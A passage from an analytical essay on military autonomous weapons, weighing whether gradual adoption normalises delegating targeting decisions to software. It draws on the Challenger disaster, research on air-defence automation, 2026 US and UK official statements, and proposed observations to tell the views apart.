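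Programmes do stop after some failures. Testing of the YFQ-42A paused when one crashed, and the type later fired a missile. The pause is weak evidence that a force would withdraw a targeting function after it chose the wrong target, because a crash is expensive and obvious to the programme that owns the aircraft, while a missile strike on the wrong lorry may cost the programme little and go unnoticed.

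### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a careful organisation can lose its own standard. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

Engineers had designed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the rings that sealed them. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one. The engineers found that a ring with much deeper damage still sealed in a test, and concluded that they had a safety margin. Rings on later flights were damaged too. The working standard moved from no erosion to erosion within the range that earlier flights had survived, and then to some gas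 passing the first ring, because a second ring lay behind it. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather. Managers overruled them, partly because the engineers could not prove that the cold was dangerous.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People depart from their own standard, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they treat the departure as normal. She found that managers had mostly followed the rules, documented the damage and signed the reviews, and she rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule.

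The shuttle programme had many approval gates and still drifted, so approval gates alone are not enough. A gate stops this kind of drift only if reviewers compare the system with a fixed standard. If they compare it with the last version that did no visible harm, they may approve every step.

Something similar could happen with the targeting software that at first only outlines launchers and later presents five for the operator to approve with a single confirmation, because each release differs only slightly from the one before. Directive 3000.09 also gained an exemption for the defence of unmanned systems in 2023, but one extension is not enough to establish a trend.

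Supporters of gradual adoption can object that relaxing a standard is not always deviance. The first rule may have been too strict because nobody yet knew how the system behaved, and rules are supposed to change as people learn. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, offered a way to tell justified changes from deviance. Shuttle officials claimed a safety factor of three because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which an O-ring failed. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the erosion varied.

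His point applies to the patrol drones in version 2. If 12 vetoes in a month arrive with less than two seconds left and no lorry is destroyed, that does not show the margin is safe. The army has reason to relax the veto rule only if it knows why the vetoes were late and why they will not get any later.

The comparison with Challenger has a weakness, though, because shuttle engineers had an agreed expectation to depart from. Campaigners wanted the law to require meaningful human control over individual attacks, as Amoroso and Tamburrini recall in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, but governments never accepted that standard. A government that allows less control therefore breaks no promise of its own. The standards that governments did adopt are vaguer and harder to enforce, because no official can show that a weapon has drifted below an "appropriate"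 level of judgment if nobody specified the level.

### Scrutiny, staff and rivals

A system's good record makes operators check it less, through automation bias, and can have the same effect on institutions. Checking less is sometimes reasonable, since inspectors have limited time and should use it on systems that fail. The argument that gradual adoption normalises delegation depends on the stronger claim that organisations stop checking even where they have no other way of finding errors.

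Recent changes in Britain show how hard that is to prove. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that the Ministry of Defence gave a £100 million taskforce for military AI "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". The ministry also replaced its AI ethics panel with a more general group of expert advisers. Drone Wars UK campaigns against armed drones, and exemptions from purchasing rules do not necessarily weaken any check on a weapon. If scrutiny has fallen, hurry is the more likely cause here too, since ministers did not say that years of good results had made the old controls unnecessary.

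Staff cuts can make a increase in autonomy slow to reverse. Suppose an army has 400 patrol drones. In version 1 each operator handles four drones, so the army needs 100 operators on duty and 400 across four shifts. In version 3 each operator handles 40, so it needs only 10 on duty and 40 in total. If the army moves the other 360 to new jobs and later wants version 1 back, the remaining operators can fly only 40 drones at a time, a tenth of the fleet. At 30 new operators a month, restoring the rest would take a year.

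Armies can avoid this by keeping a reserve of trained operators and making them practise. They can also rebuild a skill after losing it. The US Naval Academy started teaching navigation by the stars again in 2015, years after dropping it, out of concern that satellite navigation might fail. But a reserve costs money every year, which cancels part of the saving that made version 3 attractive. This kind of spending also tends to be cut after several years in which the reserve is not needed.

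Rivals matter because a force at war may lose people if it gives up a function that its enemy keeps. Governments have still renounced weapons that others kept, including anti-personnel landmines. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. If a rival's behaviour can lead states to abandon a treaty that has been in force for two decades, it can surely discourage an army from returning to version 1.

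This argument is strongest for functions that help an army survive, such as lock-on under jamming. It is much weaker for selecting targets within an area, because a rival gains little by firing at the wrong lorries. Fear of falling behind can still lead officials to copy both functions.

### Bode's argument about air defence

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that armed forces set standards of human control by what they do, often before diplomats discuss those standards. At least 89 militaries use air-defence systems. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 such systems and studied human control in four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft.

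Bode and Watts argue that, over several decades, developers gave these systems more tasks and operators went from controlling them to watching them. Operators still had to notice within seconds when a fast and complicated system made a mistake, a small job that is almost impossible to do well. Specialists recognised the problem and forces changed some of their procedures, but nobody seriously reconsidered whether to add more automation. Bode and Watts conclude that militaries have tacitly accepted this reduced role as appropriate.

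They call such an understanding of what is appropriate a norm, which can form without anyone announcing it or voting for it. They fear that this norm undermines the UN talks, where diplomats are trying to define adequate human control while armed forces already practise something less. In a 2023 article cited by HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, Bode developed the contrast between norms that grow out of practice and norms that governments debate in public.

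Vaughan studied an organisation that drifted away from its own standard. Bode studied air defence, where there was no agreed standard for human control until practice created one, so her argument does not require anyone to have broken a rule.

The best evidence that gradual adoption normalises delegation is the way people use air defence in arguments about autonomy. Horowitz and Scharre based their test of human control partly on it, and supporters of autonomy cite it as a precedent, so one accepted practice has become a reason to accept others.

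The evidence from the catalogue and the four failures is more limited. The catalogue lists automated features, which shows what machines can do but little about what officers consider acceptable. The four failures were chosen because an aircraft was lost, so they cannot show how often supervision works. In the Vincennes case, the crew misread accurate data and the captain gave the order to fire, so delegation to software was at most part of the cause.

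It is also unclear whether human control of air defence used to be better. In July 1943, American gunners near Sicily, aiming and firing by hand, shot down 23 of 144 transport aircraft carrying American paratroopers. Bode and Watts could reply that manual fire left no doubt about who had made the decision. That is true and matters for accountability, but it does not show that less automation would have saved more airliners.

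The norm may also be confined to air defence. The American exemption covers only supervised weapons that defend against objects, which suggests that officials saw missile defence as a special case. Bode, in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, extends the concern to loitering munitions in Ukraine, citing reports that some use force without human approval in the final stage. That description also fits lock-on, where a pilot chose the target seconds earlier. Without documented routine use of drones that choose their own targets, the evidence from Ukraine better supports the claim that the human role is shrinking than the claim that it has disappeared.

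Bode and Watts would set a legal limit. Operators must understand the situation and how the system makes its targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses. They must be able to question its recommendations, and they should also be able to abort. Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use decisive, and they warn that better training alone cannot provide it.

DiNapoli takes nearly the opposite view of where control happens. He supports meaningful human control as a standard for targeting, but thinks people can establish it at several stages of a system's development and use, and that the Pentagon already applies such a standard, though in a disjointed way. Whether control has declined depends largely on which view is right. Removing an approval step always reduces control if only the moment of use counts, but if design and planning also count, an army can keep as much control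 as before by tightening the limits on area and hours. The example of the closed road in the river valley supports DiNapoli's view, while the open valley supports that of Bode and Watts.

### What officials said in 2026

The clearest official sign of a move towards delegation is the American targeting doctrine of April 2026, in which a new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to Bloomberg, which reviewed the unpublished text, the doctrine also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

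The same document warns that commanders must avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and that they remain responsible for what happens in their area. An appendix states that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". The document also says that AI-enhanced decisions require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply any.

A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Taken literally, the second claim is hard to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, but it could be accurate if the official did not count Patriot as AI.

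These two texts do not contradict each other, because the chapter is about the future and the official spoke about the present. The doctrine shows that planners consider machine initiative likely enough to prepare for, but not that any unit works this way. The official's sentence shows only how the Pentagon describes itself, and nobody outside can check that description without records of actual strikes.

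The order of events matters more to the argument about normalisation than what either text says. The Pentagon wrote down the next stage before it had updated its policy on autonomous weapons or published any evidence that monitoring would be enough. Bosch and colleagues criticise a similar habit in industry, where "maturity" models treat autonomy as the goal and rank organisations by their progress towards it. However, planners can describe a future stage without committing to it, and it would be stranger for a chapter on the future of targeting to leave out AI than to include it.

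American officials have not moved steadily in one direction, either. DiNapoli quotes a general who told senators in February 2020 that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. A year later, a colonel responsible for defence against small drones said his office had no authority to take the human out of the loop. In 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer doubted that a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. These officials worked on different systems, so their differences may reflect their jobs more than a change of policy.

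Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sounded stricter at a technology conference in early November 2026. "We have to have appropriate human judgment at every level. Period," he said, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. He also said that the military was still quite conservative in its use of AI, and that officers developed targets mainly from intelligence reports, satellite images and other human work.

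Michael's "period" makes his statement sound firmer than it is. American policy leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation, so he could sincerely say this and still approve version 3 of the patrol drones. His description of current practice is more informative, since an official who wants to advertise American technology has little reason to understate it. However, the same report notes that an AI targeting system had played a part in planning the strike that hit a girls' school in Iran in February, and that the United States had not released the findings of its investigation.

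Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) sees the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. It says that Hegseth's January memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. That seems wrong, because Bloomberg and the Congressional Research Service later described the requirement as still in force. Human control could still erode, though, if officials keep the requirement but apply it less and less strictly.

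### The British debate

In May 2026 Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop, but that forces must be able to remove the human "when required, because our adversaries won't care". The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Semafor reports that other NATO countries are also debating looser constraints.

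Carns insisted that his view fitted existing policy, and the wording arguably supports him. The 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that "identify, select and attack targets", so it already covers weapons that select targets. It does not state that a person must choose each target, although many people had understood Britain to require this. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls the wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

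Carns also said that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Bode worries about this step, in which a minister uses an existing practice to argue that a wider one would be nothing new. Carns may well be right about the missiles, but that would not establish how large an area they search, for how long and among what traffic.

By early December the official wording had not changed. Luke Pollard, another defence minister, told Parliament that Britain would use autonomous weapons with context-appropriate human involvement and keep people accountable for decisions about force, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. The other minister's remark and the review of uncrewed-system rules that began in February do not show that Britain has dropped human involvement.

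A principle of Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect sensors with weapons, may matter more in practice. Under it, assurance, law, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Researchers quoted by UK Defence Journal object that safeguards inherently slow things down. The principle could sensibly mean that lawyers and testers should finish their work before the moment of attack. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* similarly recommends delegating authority for speed while keeping strong safeguards. But if checks are never allowed to delay an attack, they cannot be used to stop one.

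An accident three weeks before Carns spoke illustrates the danger. On 7 May, two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times about an unconfirmed theory that the drones were aimed at a Russian oil site and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves after jamming disrupted them. If that is true, they hit the right type of target in the wrong country.

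### Could insisting on a person cause harm?

Both arguments assume that less human control is a loss. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, used to doubt that autonomous weapons could obey the law of war, as did a University of Birmingham commission he chaired in 2014. In 2026 he told The Guardian that he had changed his mind, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. He now thinks that AI can assess whether a target is legitimate, whether the system has identified it correctly and whether civilians will die. Developers would have to turn the ethics that armed forces already apply into a form machines can use, and a person would remain on the loop.

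People make errors that machines avoid. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro, 2026) points out that drone pilots suffer from fatigue, distress and overload, which slow their reactions and lead to mistakes. Waiting for approval can also lead to deaths. If ten attack drones approach a city within a minute and one operator needs 15 seconds to approve each interception, six go unanswered. Two more operators would solve that problem, so the harm comes partly from understaffing, but extra operators would not help a ship that has only 28 seconds in total to respond.

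Defence against missiles and drones is therefore the strongest case for Omand's view. Attacks on vehicles and people are a much harder case. Testers can measure a machine's error rate in recognising launchers, but the law also requires a judgement about whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and experts do not agree on the correct answers needed to score a machine on that. Zampaglione and colleagues add that a machine can act as a "moral buffer" between people and the results of their decisions, and that nobody can hold it responsible.

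There is little evidence yet that AI protects civilians. Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) cites figures from the monitoring group Airwars on Somalia, where the US military began using the Maven targeting system in December 2017. Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to American forces in the two years before and 153 in the two years after. Documented civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 0.39 to 0.52 per strike. The figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they cannot show what effect it had, because American commanders also loosened their targeting rules in that period and let lower ranks approve strikes.

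A more modest version of the third view seems right. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any anomaly to a person. Software that can only hold up an attack adds protection even if it is often wrong, though it causes some delay, whereas software that can start an attack needs far better evidence. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* stresses attackers' legal duty to verify targets, which an automatic check could also help them meet.

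If Omand is right about some weapons, a falling share of human approvals would not by itself prove that anything had gone wrong. The army would first need to have compared people and software on the same cases, using a standard that neither the developer nor the commander could change afterwards.

### Observations that would separate the views

| Observation | Expected if control is preserved | Expected if delegation becomes normal | Public record by December 2026 |
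|---|---|---|---|
| A stage reversed after a failure | Forces withdraw a targeting function after wrong hits or near misses | They correct the software and keep the function, whatever happens | Pauses after crashes; no announced withdrawal of a targeting function |
| Refusal rates over time | Operators go on catching a steady share of the errors | The share they catch falls as the record improves | No published rates |
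| Use of waivers | Few, short and followed by a full review | Renewed, or extended to new weapons | No published American figures; a British taskforce has exemptions from some controls |
| Criteria fixed before a trial | A written threshold, and some systems that fail it | A threshold set or relaxed after the results | Ukraine's September 2026 test had a pass mark for hits, though the armed forces already used many such systems |

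Operators' refusal rate falls both when the software improves and when operators stop checking, so it is useful only alongside an independent check of what they approved.

Waivers also need to be counted as a share of the weapons reviewed. Three waivers among 40 reviewed weapons would suggest that waivers were exceptions, while three among four would suggest that they had become the normal route. Congress should now receive notices of American waivers, but it would also have to know how many weapons went through the full review to calculate that share.

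Reversals are probably the most telling evidence of whether gradual adoption preserves control, provided that the failure embarrassed nobody. If a force goes back to version 1 because of a dozen late vetoes, when nobody has died and no journalists are involved, it is following its own standard. If it withdraws a function after a public scandal, it may be responding to the scandal instead.

Criteria are the easiest to verify. An army may have good reasons to keep a threshold secret, since an enemy could use it to learn how often the software fails. The army could still give a sealed copy to an outside auditor, such as GAO, before the trial. The auditor could then report whether the system had met the original figure without revealing it.
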